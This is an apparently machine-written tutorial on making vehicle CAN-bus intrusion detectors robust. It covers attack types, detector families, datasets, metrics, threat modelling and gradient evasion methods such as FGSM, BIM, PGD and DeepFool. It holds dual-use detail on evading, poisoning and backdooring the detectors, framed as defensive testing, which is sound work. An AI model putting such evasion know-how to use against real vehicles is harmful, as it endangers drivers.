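# Making AI-based vehicle intrusion detection robust against attack

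## In-vehicle networks, learned intrusion detectors and attacks on models

A modern car contains many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). Each runs one or more functions, such as the brakes or the dashboard, and they exchange data over a shared network, which in most vehicles is the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors this traffic, or logs of it, and raises an alarm on signs of an attack. Engineers wrote the early detectors as sets of rules. Many newer ones use a machine-learning model, which can detect attacks that nobody described in advance. The model is also a new target, because an attacker who understands how it classifies traffic can try to evade it or corrupt what it learns.

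### How ECUs communicate over CAN

In CAN, an ECU broadcasts a message, called a frame, on the bus. Every other ECU receives it and uses or ignores the content depending on the identifier at the start of the frame. *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2024) singles out two fields that matter for intrusion detection: an 11-bit identifier (ID) and a payload of up to eight bytes. The payload contains several values, called signals. For instance, an engine controller might send engine speed, road speed and the odometer reading under ID 0x102 every 0.05 seconds, and the angles of the accelerator and brake pedals under ID 0x45D every 0.01 seconds. Frames with the same ID carry the same signals in the same layout, usually at a fixed rate, and normally only one ECU sends a given ID.

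The ID also sets priority. When two ECUs start to transmit at the same moment, the frame with the lower ID goes first and the other ECU waits. An attacker who floods the bus with ID 0 frames can therefore stop all other ECUs from transmitting.

CAN has neither authentication nor encryption, so a single compromised ECU can send frames under any ID, and message authentication codes are hard to fit into CAN's short payload (Shahriar, Xiao and colleagues, 2022, *CANShield*). In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) showed that they could remotely take physical control of some functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the news broke (Fowler, 2016). A recall closes one entry point, but the CAN bus still accepts any well-formed frame from any node, which is the argument for adding a detector as a second line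 of defence.

An attacker with access to the bus can do roughly three things. A fabrication attack adds frames. Because the legitimate ECU keeps transmitting, the receivers get contradictory values, so the attacker has to drown out the true frames or follow each one immediately with a false one. A suspension attack removes frames, for example by causing so many transmission errors that the victim ECU disconnects itself, as the CAN standard requires of a faulty node. A masquerade attack combines the two by silencing a legitimate ECU and sending messages in its place at the expected rate. Verma and colleagues class the Jeep attack as a masquerade. They also stress how much skill such an attack takes, which is one reason no public dataset they surveyed contains a real one.

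### Families of detector

Timing-based detectors rely on the regularity of CAN traffic. They learn how often each ID should appear, or in what order IDs follow one another, and raise an alarm when frames come too fast, too slowly or not at all. They can detect fabrication and suspension, often with very simple rules, but not a competent masquerade, which leaves the timing unchanged.

Payload-based detectors analyze the content of messages. Some take the raw bytes, which requires no knowledge of the car. Others first decode the bytes into signals such as speed or temperature. Manufacturers keep the layout of these signals secret and change it between models, so outsiders have to reconstruct it from recorded traffic. Shahriar and colleagues argue that decoding is worth the effort because detectors built on undecoded payloads tend to raise more false alarms and to give alarms that are harder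 to explain.

Several kinds of model can use either kind of input. A supervised classifier learns from frames labelled benign or malicious. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, trained five such classifiers on the eight payload bytes: a decision tree, which applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to individual bytes; three ensembles that combine many trees (random forest, extra trees and XGBoost); and a neural network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each model classifies every frame independently of the frames before it. The approach depends on examples of attacks, which most developers lack.

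Autoencoders and predictors need only normal traffic for training. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Because it has learned only from normal traffic, it should reconstruct such traffic well and anything else badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual the input is. A predictor forecasts the next payload from the preceding ones and uses the difference between the forecast and the actual payload as its measure.

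*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models on real traffic with attacks inserted by software. All six caught at least 84 per cent of randomly altered payloads. When the attack replaced 25 consecutive payloads with genuine ones from another moment, CANdito, an autoencoder that processes 40 frames at a time, caught 36 per cent, and the four predictors caught between 21 and 27 per cent. A simple autoencoder that processes one frame at a time caught practically none. When the attack instead sent the replayed frames alongside the genuine ones, the predictors caught 54 to 69 per cent and CANdito 42 per cent. The choice of model family therefore depends on which attack matters most.

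### From a message to an alarm

CANet, a detector from the Bosch group, is a good worked example because *CANet* (Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues, 2019) describes every step from payload to alarm. In the paper's schematic traffic, a frame with ID A carries six signals with the values 13, 44.01, 39.67, 1, 0 and 2. Preprocessing scales each value to between 0 and 1.

CANet has a separate small LSTM, a recurrent network that retains a memory of earlier inputs, for each ID. The network for ID A takes in the six values, and its output updates A's portion of the joint latent vector, a longer list of numbers that represents the current state of the whole bus. Further layers reconstruct the signals of every ID from this vector. One of those layers has fewer neurons than there are signals, and this bottleneck forces the network to use relations between signals. Road speed and engine speed move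 together in normal driving, so CANet should reconstruct a false road speed poorly if it contradicts the engine speed.

The anomaly score of a signal is the squared difference between the value that arrived, $s$, and the rebuilt value, $\hat{s}$:

$$e = (\hat{s} - s)^2$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the third signal runs from 0 to 100, so that 39.67 becomes 0.3967, and the network rebuilds it as 0.391. The score is about 0.00003, which is below this signal's threshold of 0.0004, so the signal is not flagged. If an attacker overwrites the value with 75, and the network, influenced by the other signals, rebuilds it as 0.45, the score rises to 0.09 and exceeds the threshold. CANet then stores a 1 for that signal and raises the overall alarm, as it does whenever any signal has a stored 1. The next frame with the same ID can clear that 1.

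Hanselmann and colleagues deliberately calibrated their detector without attack data. They ran normal traffic through the trained model and set each signal's threshold at the 99.99th percentile of its scores, so about one normal reading in 10,000 will exceed it. A signal that arrives every 0.01 seconds would therefore cross its threshold about once every 100 seconds. With the 20 signals in their experiments, and assuming independent errors, at least one signal would be over its threshold 0.2 per cent of the time. They say the score may need refinement before it is used in a vehicle, where they think no false positive is tolerable because an alarm might advise the driver to stop or visit a mechanic.

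A higher threshold is the obvious remedy, but every increase also widens the range of false values an attacker can send without triggering an alarm.

### Why a learned boundary can be exploited

The score measures how far an input is from recorded traffic, not how much harm it could do, which depends on how the car responds. Distance and harm usually go together, since most crude attacks look nothing like normal driving, but the model isn't trained to link them. It learns correlations in a sample of traffic, and a dangerous input can still match them.

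In a replay attack, every payload is one that a legitimate ECU really sent. A replayed road speed of zero is harmless at a traffic light but could be disastrous on a motorway, and a detector can recognise it only by its mismatch with the other messages on the network. In the comparison by Longari and colleagues, detection rates for replayed payloads were low even though nobody had tuned the attacks against the detectors.

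Supervised classifiers have a different gap, because they draw a boundary between benign frames and the particular attacks in the training set, and label everything in between by extrapolation. Verma and colleagues recorded an attack in which false frames set the speedometer byte to its maximum, 255. A decision tree could separate those frames from normal ones with a single test on that byte. If the threshold were just below 255, a value of 250 would pass as benign, though it would mislead the driver about as much.

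An attacker can use trial and error to look for harmful inputs that the detector will score as normal or, with access to the model or a stand-in, compute how to change a payload to lower its anomaly score. The altered payload must still form a valid frame and do the intended damage. Longari and colleagues found that altering slowly drifting signals until they evaded detection often produced packets that closely resembled normal ones and had lost their intended effect. The number of inputs that are both harmful and normal-looking must therefore be measured separately for each detector and each function of the car.

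### Attacks on the model

Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*, note that attacks on vehicle intrusion detectors can make malicious traffic pass as benign or benign traffic pass as malicious. Four kinds of attack deserve separate treatment because they happen at different times and need different defences.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malicious input at run time so that the detector classifies it as normal. For example, an attacker who has silenced the ECU that reports road speed could change the false reading slightly with each frame instead of all at once. The test data for CANet include such an attack, in which a signal drifts slowly from its true value towards the one the attacker wants.

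An attacker can also force false alarms by making harmless traffic look malicious. A compromised entertainment unit might send temperature readings with slightly altered bytes that change nothing in the car but set off the detector on every trip. Hossain and Moriano list the consequences as unnecessary countermeasures and a loss of trust in the system. Arguably worse, a manufacturer tired of complaints may raise the detection threshold, which makes evasion easier.

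Poisoning corrupts the data used to train, calibrate or update a detector. CANShield, the detector of Shahriar and colleagues, could plausibly be poisoned. In one of its two training arrangements, the vehicle stores normal traffic and periodically sends it to the cloud, where the models train. An attacker already on the bus during the recording could mix in false brake readings, and the new model would learn them as part of normal driving. However, Longari and colleagues observe that corrupted data often has to get past human checks or an earlier version of the same detector. Poisoning can also have a more selective result called a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misjudge any input with a chosen trigger. For example, the detector might work perfectly in every test yet accept any false steering frame in which an otherwise unused byte holds a certain value.

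Model copying makes evasion and forced alarms easier to prepare, though it harms nobody on the road by itself. An attacker who buys a car of the same make and model can record its traffic and train a similar detector on it, or can send frames to the car's own detector and note which ones raise an alarm. The attacker can then test attacks on the copy for as long as needed, without the manufacturer seeing. How much this helps depends on how closely the copy matches the target detector, which in turn depends on what the attacker knows about the target.

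### Three public datasets

Claims about detectors are based on recorded traffic, but few public recordings contain realistic attacks, because making them requires a car that someone is willing to damage, a safe place to drive it and considerable hacking skill. Much of the evidence on attacks against learned detectors comes from three datasets.

| Dataset | Normal traffic | Attacks | Main weakness |
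|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking | One car | Four kinds, all by injection of extra frames | Attacks easy to detect; car not driving during them |
| ROAD | One car, 12 recordings, about 3 hours | 33 recordings, about 30 minutes | Simulated masquerades; one vehicle |
| ReCAN | Two cars and three trucks, about 36 million frames | None; researchers add synthetic ones | Effect on the vehicle unknown |

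HCRL, the Hacking and Countermeasures Research Lab, recorded the Car-Hacking dataset through the diagnostic port of a real car while injecting frames. One attack floods the bus by sending a frame with ID 0 every 0.3 milliseconds, another sends a frame with a random ID and payload every 0.5 milliseconds, and two more send false gear or engine-speed readings every millisecond. Each attack recording holds 300 intrusions of three to five seconds. Even the simplest timing rule can detect frames injected at these rates. All six payload-based detectors tested by Longari and colleagues also caught every false gear and engine-speed frame.

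Verma and colleagues found a deeper flaw in the Car-Hacking dataset when they decoded its traffic. The car was driving in the attack-free recording but not in the attack recordings, so a model trained on attack-free traffic and tested on attack traffic may respond to whether the car is moving. They advise against using the dataset even to test a simple detector. The literature has many near-perfect results on Car-Hacking, which still seems to be the most widely used dataset, but this flaw means they deserve little weight.

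ROAD, which Verma and colleagues produced at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is much harder. Its abstract gives over 3.5 hours of traffic, but the paper's table adds up to 3 hours and 27 minutes. During all the attacks, the researchers drove the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in the laboratory, and they confirmed the physical effect of each attack. For instance, four contradictory wheel speeds made the accelerator stop working. In the attacks on particular signals, they injected a single false frame right after each true one, which is the least conspicuous way to inject. They then made masquerade versions of these recordings by deleting the true frames. Of the 33 attack recordings, 13 are such edited copies, so only 20 are independent. A tester learns very little by training a detector on an original and testing it on the edited copy.

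Zago, Longari and colleagues (2020) collected the *ReCAN* dataset to help researchers decode CAN traffic. It comes mostly from city and highway driving and contains no attacks. Longari and colleagues later took more than two hours of this traffic, recorded from an Alfa Romeo Giulia, and used software to insert attacks on 12 IDs. This method allows subtle and varied attacks, including the replays and slow drifts described above, without putting anyone at risk. However, no car ever received the altered frames, so nobody knows whether the car would have reacted.

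### Measuring a detector

A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes of a test. The one below follows from Hossain and Moriano's reported results for their neural network on ROAD, before any attack on the model.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious frames (14,899) | 11,118 true positives (TP) | 3,781 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign frames (450,554) | 384 false positives (FP) | 450,170 true negatives (TN) |

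Recall is the share of malicious frames that the detector catches, TP / (TP + FN), here 11,118 out of 14,899, or 74.6 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 96.7 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of benign frames that raise an alarm, FP / (FP + TN), here 0.085 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all frames judged correctly, is 99.1 per cent even though the detector missed about a quarter of the malicious frames.

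The false-positive rate, one false alarm per 1,173 benign frames, is small but not negligible. In the first drive that Zago and colleagues list for the Giulia, the bus carried about 2,600 frames a second. A detector with the same rate would raise roughly two false alarms a second on that bus without further filtering.

Precision is also misleading because it depends on how common attacks are in the test, so a precision figure means little without the proportion of malicious frames. In this test, 3.2 per cent of the frames were malicious. If one frame in a million were malicious, which is still far more than most cars will ever receive, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision below 0.1 per cent.

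The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts in a single number:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 (every judgement wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every judgement right). The neural network scores 0.845, and the random forest in the same test scores 0.908. The forest produces 951 false positives, over twice as many as the network, and 1,659 false negatives, fewer than half as many. A manufacturer might still prefer the network if its drivers would switch off a detector that raises too many false alarms, so the separate counts should appear alongside the MCC.

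MCC is most clearly useful when malicious frames are very rare. In ROAD's attack on the engine-coolant signal, 88 of 58,020 frames are malicious. The neural network missed all 88 and raised no false alarms, so its accuracy was 99.8 per cent but its MCC was zero.

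## Deciding which attackers the detector must withstand

No detector can withstand every attacker, so the designer has to decide which ones it must withstand before training or testing begins. Security engineers record that decision in a threat model. A manufacturer will usually have one for the whole car that lists the detector among the defences. The detector also needs its own threat model, in which it is the target.

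The natural order is to list the assets, name the attacker's goals, and then state what access each goal requires, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker cannot change. Published studies differ most on the last two, which largely determine how hard a test is.

### Assets, goals and access

A learned detector has five assets. The model weights are the numbers fixed by training, and an attacker can compute evasive payloads by reading them or disable the detector by overwriting them. The threshold is a much smaller target, but raising it far enough disables the detector without changing the model. The training data includes the recordings used for calibration. The alarm channel runs from the detector to the driver, another ECU or the manufacturer's security staff, whichever must react. The update path delivers new weights and thresholds, so an attacker who controls it can disable the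 detector without access to any other asset.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sort attacks on predictive models by whether they break availability, integrity or privacy. They also list the capabilities an attacker may have, such as control over training data, over the model, over its source code or over the inputs it receives in use. Another is query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. Applied to a vehicle detector, the scheme gives roughly this:

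| Goal | Asset attacked | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an intrusion (evasion) | The model's decision | Send frames on a monitored bus |
| Force false alarms | Trust in the alarm channel | Send frames on a monitored bus |
| Make an attack look normal (poisoning) | Training data | Contribute to the recordings |
| Plant a backdoor | Training data, weights or update path | Alter one of these, then send the trigger on the bus |
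| Copy the model | Weights | Take a detector apart, or query it and see its answers |
| Suppress alarms | Alarm channel | Control a device that relays them |

Suppressing alarms requires no machine learning. In many designs, the alarm would leave the car through the telematics unit, which holds the mobile connection and is also an obvious entry point for attackers. An attacker who entered through that unit could discard the alarms, however robust the model was.

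Poisoning also looks easier in a car than the general taxonomy suggests. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who control the labels of corrupted samples from those who don't. When a detector is trained only on normal traffic, every recorded frame counts as normal, so an attacker who injects frames during recording effectively controls their labels.

A threat model that lets the attacker "send frames on a monitored bus" needs to name the bus. *CANEDERLI* (Marchiori and Conti, 2024) assumes an attacker who can read and inject traffic through the diagnostic port or through a compromised connection to other vehicles or roadside equipment. In a conventional car, a central gateway connects the separate CAN networks and controls which traffic passes between them, so an attacker in the entertainment unit must get past it to reach the brakes. Sghaier and colleagues describe this route, from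 a low-privilege component to a safety-critical function, as a class of attack that an earlier survey left out. The threat model should therefore specify which node the attacker controls and which identifiers can pass from there.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, and Longari and colleagues define all three for CAN detectors. Their white-box attacker knows the detector's architecture, parameters and training data, as well as the normal behaviour of the ECU under attack. The grey-box attacker has the training data, perhaps from a leak, but not the model. The black-box attacker has only traffic from a similar vehicle, such as one of the same make and model.

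Without the model, an attacker prepares the attack on a copy, called a surrogate, and hopes that it transfers to the real detector. The definitions differ in what the attacker has for building it:

| Level | Longari and colleagues | Marchiori and Conti | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Model and training data | Model and vehicle data | Full knowledge, including any defences |
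| Grey-box | Training data only | Either the data or the model | Anything in between |
| Black-box | Data from a similar vehicle | Neither the data nor the model | Minimal or no knowledge, possibly with query access |

These differences are large enough to make a comparison misleading. Longari and colleagues simulated their black-box attacker by splitting each dataset in two, using one part for the surrogate and the other for the target. In the ReCAN tests, both parts came from the same Alfa Romeo Giulia, and both models used the same method of extracting signals. Vassilev and colleagues describe a common grey-box assumption in which the attacker knows the features and has data distributed identically to the training data. By that standard, the attacker in these tests was grey-box rather than black-box. An attacker with data from a different Giulia, with another engine or another driver,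 would presumably do worse.

Marchiori and Conti had data from three cars of different makes, so a surrogate in their framework can come from a quite different vehicle. Their grey-box level covers two different kinds of attacker, one who has the data and one who has the model. "Model" seems to mean only the architecture, because they remark that grey-box attackers use surrogates. An attacker with the trained weights could compute evasive inputs directly and would hardly need the data. A reader who compares "grey-box" results from the two papers might be comparing an attacker who has the dataset with one who knows only the architecture.

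Researchers also disagree about whether attackers can query the detector. Marchiori and Conti rule this out because, they argue, real attackers cannot reach the target model. But they also suggest that a detector running on an ECU could discard malicious messages, which would reveal its decisions. An attacker who owns the same kind of car could send a frame on one side of a gateway and watch whether it comes out on the other. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. For an ID sent 100 times a second, 1,000 queries take ten seconds, or just under seven minutes if the detector judges blocks of 40 frames and every query needs a new block. The query count doesn't come from CAN detectors, so it is only a rough guide. Still, query access clearly depends on how the detector is designed. A detector that logs silently and reports to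 the manufacturer gives an attacker much less to learn from.

"White-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are informal shorthand, so it is safer to record each item of the attacker's knowledge separately. The record should cover whether the attacker knows the detector's architecture, weights, threshold, feature extraction method and defences. It should also include which vehicle the attacker's data came from, whether the attacker sees the detector's scores, its alarms or neither, and how many times.

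For a detector that runs in the car, the main test should assume the attacker has white-box knowledge. The weights are in every vehicle sold, and a team that extracts them once has them for every car with the same software. The manufacturer already has the model, so the test takes little extra work. In tests by Longari and colleagues, their most effective attack algorithm cut recall by an average of 31 percentage points with white-box knowledge and by about 10 at either lower level of knowledge, so testing only with a surrogate model could make a detector look much safer than it is. The results also suggest that keeping the training data secret protects less than keeping the weights secret.

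The threat model should also include a crude attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. The sample can't show how common optimised attacks are, since an attack that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked uncertain. But it does show that real attackers try simple methods, and the equivalents on a CAN bus are replaying old traffic and changing a value gradually.

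### What the attacker cannot change

Much of the research on evasion began with images, where an attacker can alter any pixel slightly and still have a valid picture. An attacker has far less freedom with a CAN frame, because affecting a particular function requires using the ID that the receiving ECU listens for and the length and layout it expects for that ID.

Signal values in a CAN frame are integers within a fixed range. An eight-bit signal scaled to between 0 and 1 moves in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a smaller computed change may vanish when the value is rounded. A one-bit flag can only flip. Longari and colleagues therefore clip and round each altered signal. Marchiori and Conti convert the payload to individual bits and allow changes of up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per feature, but their attack formula has no rounding step. A change of 0.3 turns a 0 bit into 0.3, which a frame cannot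 carry, and rounding turns it back into 0. Anyone relying on such results should first check that a CAN controller could send the altered frames. Vassilev and colleagues report the same problem with malicious network traffic, where methods borrowed from continuous data produce infeasible examples.

Many payloads also contain a counter that increases by one with each frame and a checksum calculated from the other bits. Longari and colleagues leave both out of the features. This improves the detector's accuracy, but it means they don't test whether the attacker set the two fields correctly. An ordinary checksum uses no secret key, so a patient attacker can work out the formula. Designers should assume that the attacker has done so. A simple rule outside the detection model can check both fields.

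Timing is a tighter limit, because a masquerading attacker has to send frames at the same intervals as the silenced ECU. The algorithms of Longari and colleagues try up to 50 successive changes to find an evasive payload, so an attacker working live on an ID sent every 10 milliseconds would have about 0.2 milliseconds for each. The attacker could instead prepare a sequence beforehand and wait for suitable traffic, but in their tests this was practical mainly for two of the 12 IDs, both with slowly changing signals. If a detector judges several frames together, the attacker is also limited to altering the injected ones.

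Finally, the altered message must still do harm. Researchers usually limit how much an attack can change a message with a perturbation budget, written as epsilon. In image research a small budget keeps the picture recognisable, but in a car it is a poor measure of the effect. An epsilon of 0.1 allows a change of 25 km/h in an eight-bit speed signal that runs from 0 to 255 km/h, and 65 km/h in a 16-bit signal with steps of 0.01 km/h. The attacker also starts from a harmful payload, so a larger change may make the message safer. Marchiori and Conti note that too noticeable a change might nullify the attack, and in tests by Longari and colleagues the drifting signals often lost their effect.

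A better test counts an evasion only if it causes harm defined in physical terms, such as a reported speed at least 20 km/h below the true speed for at least one second.

These limits apply only to an attacker at the stated position. An attacker who has reprogrammed the gateway can switch off the detector, and improving the model cannot prevent this.

### Whether an attacker on the bus has already won

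All this assumes an attacker who controls a node on the bus. For some attacks, a detector is no help once the attacker has that control, and the effort of making it robust would be better spent on keeping attackers out. A false steering command could cause a crash in less time than it takes to send a report. Sghaier and colleagues mention a Toyota RAV4 that thieves stole in 2022 by attacking its CAN bus through a JBL speaker. An alarm that reached the manufacturer the next morning would have come too late to stop the theft.

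However, control of one node is seldom the attacker's aim. An intruder in the entertainment unit has to use trial and error to reach the brakes and learn which frames operate them. Longari and colleagues observe that attackers often send random payloads to study how a system behaves rather than to cause a specific effect. Their detectors caught most such payloads, so an alarm could come while the attacker is still exploring and limit how long the attack lasts.

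Evasion can also keep the manufacturer from learning of a flaw that every car of the model shares. Suppose that an attacker hits 20 cars and that each attack has a 20 per cent chance of causing an alarm that somebody investigates. The chance of at least one such alarm is 99 per cent. If evasion cuts the chance per car to 1 per cent, that falls to 18 per cent. Both figures assume that the cars are independent, which overstates the chance of an alarm, since detectors with identical weights will tend to miss the same prepared sequence. Evasion matters in particular because a modest detector can work well across a fleet until someone finds an input that it always misses.

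Given this objection, a detector can count as protection only against attacks that take time to prepare, carry out or repeat. Where harm follows within a fraction of a second, the protection has to come from authentication, gateway filtering or limits in the receiving ECU.

### A worked example: a payload detector on the central gateway

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, sets out a method called threat analysis and risk assessment. The analyst identifies the assets and how an attack on them could cause damage, then rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact of that damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The analyst also rates the feasibility of each attack path, from very low to high. The two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the organisation decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

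One way to rate feasibility is to add up points for five kinds of difficulty. The standard offers these values as an example, and companies may use their own:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
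| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives risks of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high, and a moderate impact gives 1, 2, 2 and 3.

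In an invented example, a car's central gateway runs a payload detector that monitors the chassis bus. The steering controller on that bus gives more assistance at lower speeds. When the detector raises an alarm, the gateway reports it to the manufacturer and switches the controller to a fixed level of assistance, which is safe at any speed but makes the steering heavy when parking. On a motorway, an attacker silences the ECU that reports road speed and sends gradually falling values in its place. If the detector misses this, the steering becomes too light and the driver may lose control, so the safety impact is severe.

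This example assumes that a flaw that gives remote control of a chassis ECU is already public and that many cars have not yet received the fix. The scores, which are also invented, so cover only the work of attacking the detector. They are in the same order as the factors above.

| Attack path | Points | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade with a surrogate trained on a similar car | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24 | Low | Severe | 3 |
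| Extract the weights and evade | 17 + 8 + 7 + 1 + 4 = 37 | Very low | Severe | 2 |
| Reuse a published evasive sequence | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5 | High | Severe | 5 |
| Force false alarms | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5 | High | Moderate | 3 |

The surrogate path is rated low-feasibility almost entirely because of the six-month estimate. A team that needed only one month would score 11, and the risk would rise from 3 to 5. Few people can estimate this time well because hardly anyone has tried this kind of attack on a real car, so the analyst should record the range of estimates as well as the result.

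Extracting the weights has a low risk rating of 2, but that rating applies to the first team to do it. If that team publishes a working sequence, all other attackers can take the path with a risk of 5. When a model runs unchanged in a whole fleet, the analyst should therefore score an attack twice, once for whoever develops it and once for those who copy it.

Forced false alarms carry the same risk as the surrogate attack, despite their milder impact, because they are so easy to cause. Better training cannot prevent them entirely, because an attacker on the bus can always send plainly malicious frames, which should raise an alarm. The response to an alarm should therefore do little harm even when an attacker triggers it, so this car switches to heavy steering instead of stopping in the road.

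The manufacturer decides to reduce the risk of evasion and writes a requirement:

> The detector shall raise an alarm in at least 95 per cent of test sequences in which a masquerade makes the reported road speed at least 20 km/h lower than the true speed for one second or longer. The alarm shall come within one second of the difference first reaching 20 km/h. The attacker knows the detector's weights, threshold, feature extraction and all defences. The attacker may choose any values for the road-speed frame that fit its length and range, and sends it with a correct counter and checksum and normal timing. With the same threshold, the detector shall raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours of attack-free driving.

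The 20 km/h and one-second figures have to come from the engineers responsible for the steering, who can work out how much error a driver can handle and for how long. The same requirement must include the false-alarm limit, because without it a detector that raised an alarm at every frame would pass.

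## Attacks on a running detector: missed intrusions and forced false alarms

The requirement for the gateway detector assumes an attacker who knows the weights, the threshold and every defence. In a test, a tester working for the manufacturer has to play that attacker and search for harmful messages that the detector scores as normal. The usual search methods come from research on image classifiers. Any of them can fail even when the detector is easy to evade, so the tester needs to know how they work before trusting a search that finds no such messages.

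### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Longari and colleagues describe the attacker's task as finding the valid message that raises no alarm and differs least from the original malicious one. If $x$ is the original message, $S$ the anomaly score and $\theta$ the threshold, the task is

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x^*} \delta(x^*, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x^*) \le \theta, \quad x^* \in D$$

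Here $\delta$ measures the difference between two messages, and $D$ is the set of messages a CAN controller could send. The formula has no term for harm, so it relies on the assumption that a message close to the original still does most of the same damage.

Suppose a toy detector computes the score $2a - b$ from two features, $a$ and $b$, and raises an alarm when the score is above 0.5. A malicious message with features (0.6, 0.2) scores 1.0. The attacker can reduce the score by lowering $a$ or raising $b$. Changing each feature by 0.2 gives (0.4, 0.4), which scores 0.4 and passes. If $b$ is a counter that must not change, the attacker can only lower $a$. Lowering it by 0.2 reduces the score to 0.6, which still raises an alarm.

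The fixed counter makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. The attacker has to change $a$ by 0.25 when $b$ is fixed, compared with about 0.17 for each feature when both can change. If the threshold were 0.8, changing each feature by 0.07 would be enough.

In the toy detector, the attacker can read the best direction from the formula. In a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient, written $\nabla S(x)$, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. The toy detector's gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, but a network's gradient varies from point to point. The attacker computes it with backpropagation, the same method developers use to adjust the weights in training, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.

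### Four ways to search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = \text{clip}\big(x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla S(x))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each feature, so every feature moves by the full budget $\varepsilon$, and clipping returns any value outside the valid range to its edge. With a budget of 0.2, this gives (0.4, 0.4) in the toy case. No other change within that budget would lower the toy score further, because it is linear. On a real network, the gradient at the starting point is a poor predictor of how the score changes farther away, so a single large step can fail.

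The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla S(x_t))\big), \quad x_0 = x$$

With steps of 0.05, the toy score goes from 1.0 to 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and finally 0.40.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds an explicit limit on the total change. After each step it moves the message back to the nearest point within $\varepsilon$ of the original, an operation written $\Pi_\varepsilon$:

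$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla S(x_t))\big)$$

If the limit in the toy case is 0.15, the score can't fall below 0.55, however many steps the attacker takes. Researchers use the names BIM and PGD loosely. The original BIM already limited the total change, and many papers reserve "PGD" for a version that starts from several random points within the limit. A test report should therefore state the step size, the limit, the number of steps and the number of starts.

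DeepFool has no fixed step size. It estimates how far away the threshold is, as if the score were linear, and moves straight there with a small overshoot $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - (1+\eta)\,\frac{S(x_t) - \theta}{\lVert \nabla S(x_t) \rVert_2^2}\,\nabla S(x_t)$$

In the toy case, the step without overshoot leads to (0.4, 0.3), which scores exactly 0.5. A 2 per cent overshoot lowers the score to 0.49. DeepFool changes $b$ half as much as $a$ because $b$ has half the influence on the score.

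*Investigating the Impact of Evasion Attacks Against Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cerracchio, Longari and colleagues, 2024) adapts these methods to CAN in three variants, which the larger 2025 study also uses. Decay BIM shrinks its step by a constant factor at each iteration. L2 BIM divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, so more influential features change more. The third variant is DeepFool with the detector's threshold as the boundary. All three alter only the attacker's own frames, round the result to values that a payload can carry, and stop at the first version that evades detection. None has PGD's fixed limit on the total change, so a message that evades detection can differ greatly from the original.

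Two details of these variants can make a weak detector look strong. Suppose decay BIM starts with a step of 0.08 in the toy case and halves it each time. The steps always total less than 0.16, so the score stays above 0.52 and the attack fails, even though a change of 0.17 would evade the detector. DeepFool can fail when some features may not change. Suppose $b$ is fixed, and the algorithm computes the full step and then cancels the part that belongs to $b$. Each round removes about 82 per cent of the remaining excess over the threshold, so the score approaches 0.5 without reaching it. Computing the step from $a$ alone would succeed at once.

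Anyone reimplementing the DeepFool variant should also follow the equation, not the printed pseudocode. In both papers, the pseudocode adds the step instead of subtracting it as the equation does, and adding it would raise the score.

### Earlier attacks on vehicle detectors

The first studies in this field had quite different targets and methods. Longari and colleagues report that in 2021 Li, Lin and Xiong used FGSM and BIM to attack a recurrent classifier that monitored in-vehicle Ethernet, and cut its recall to as little as 2 per cent.

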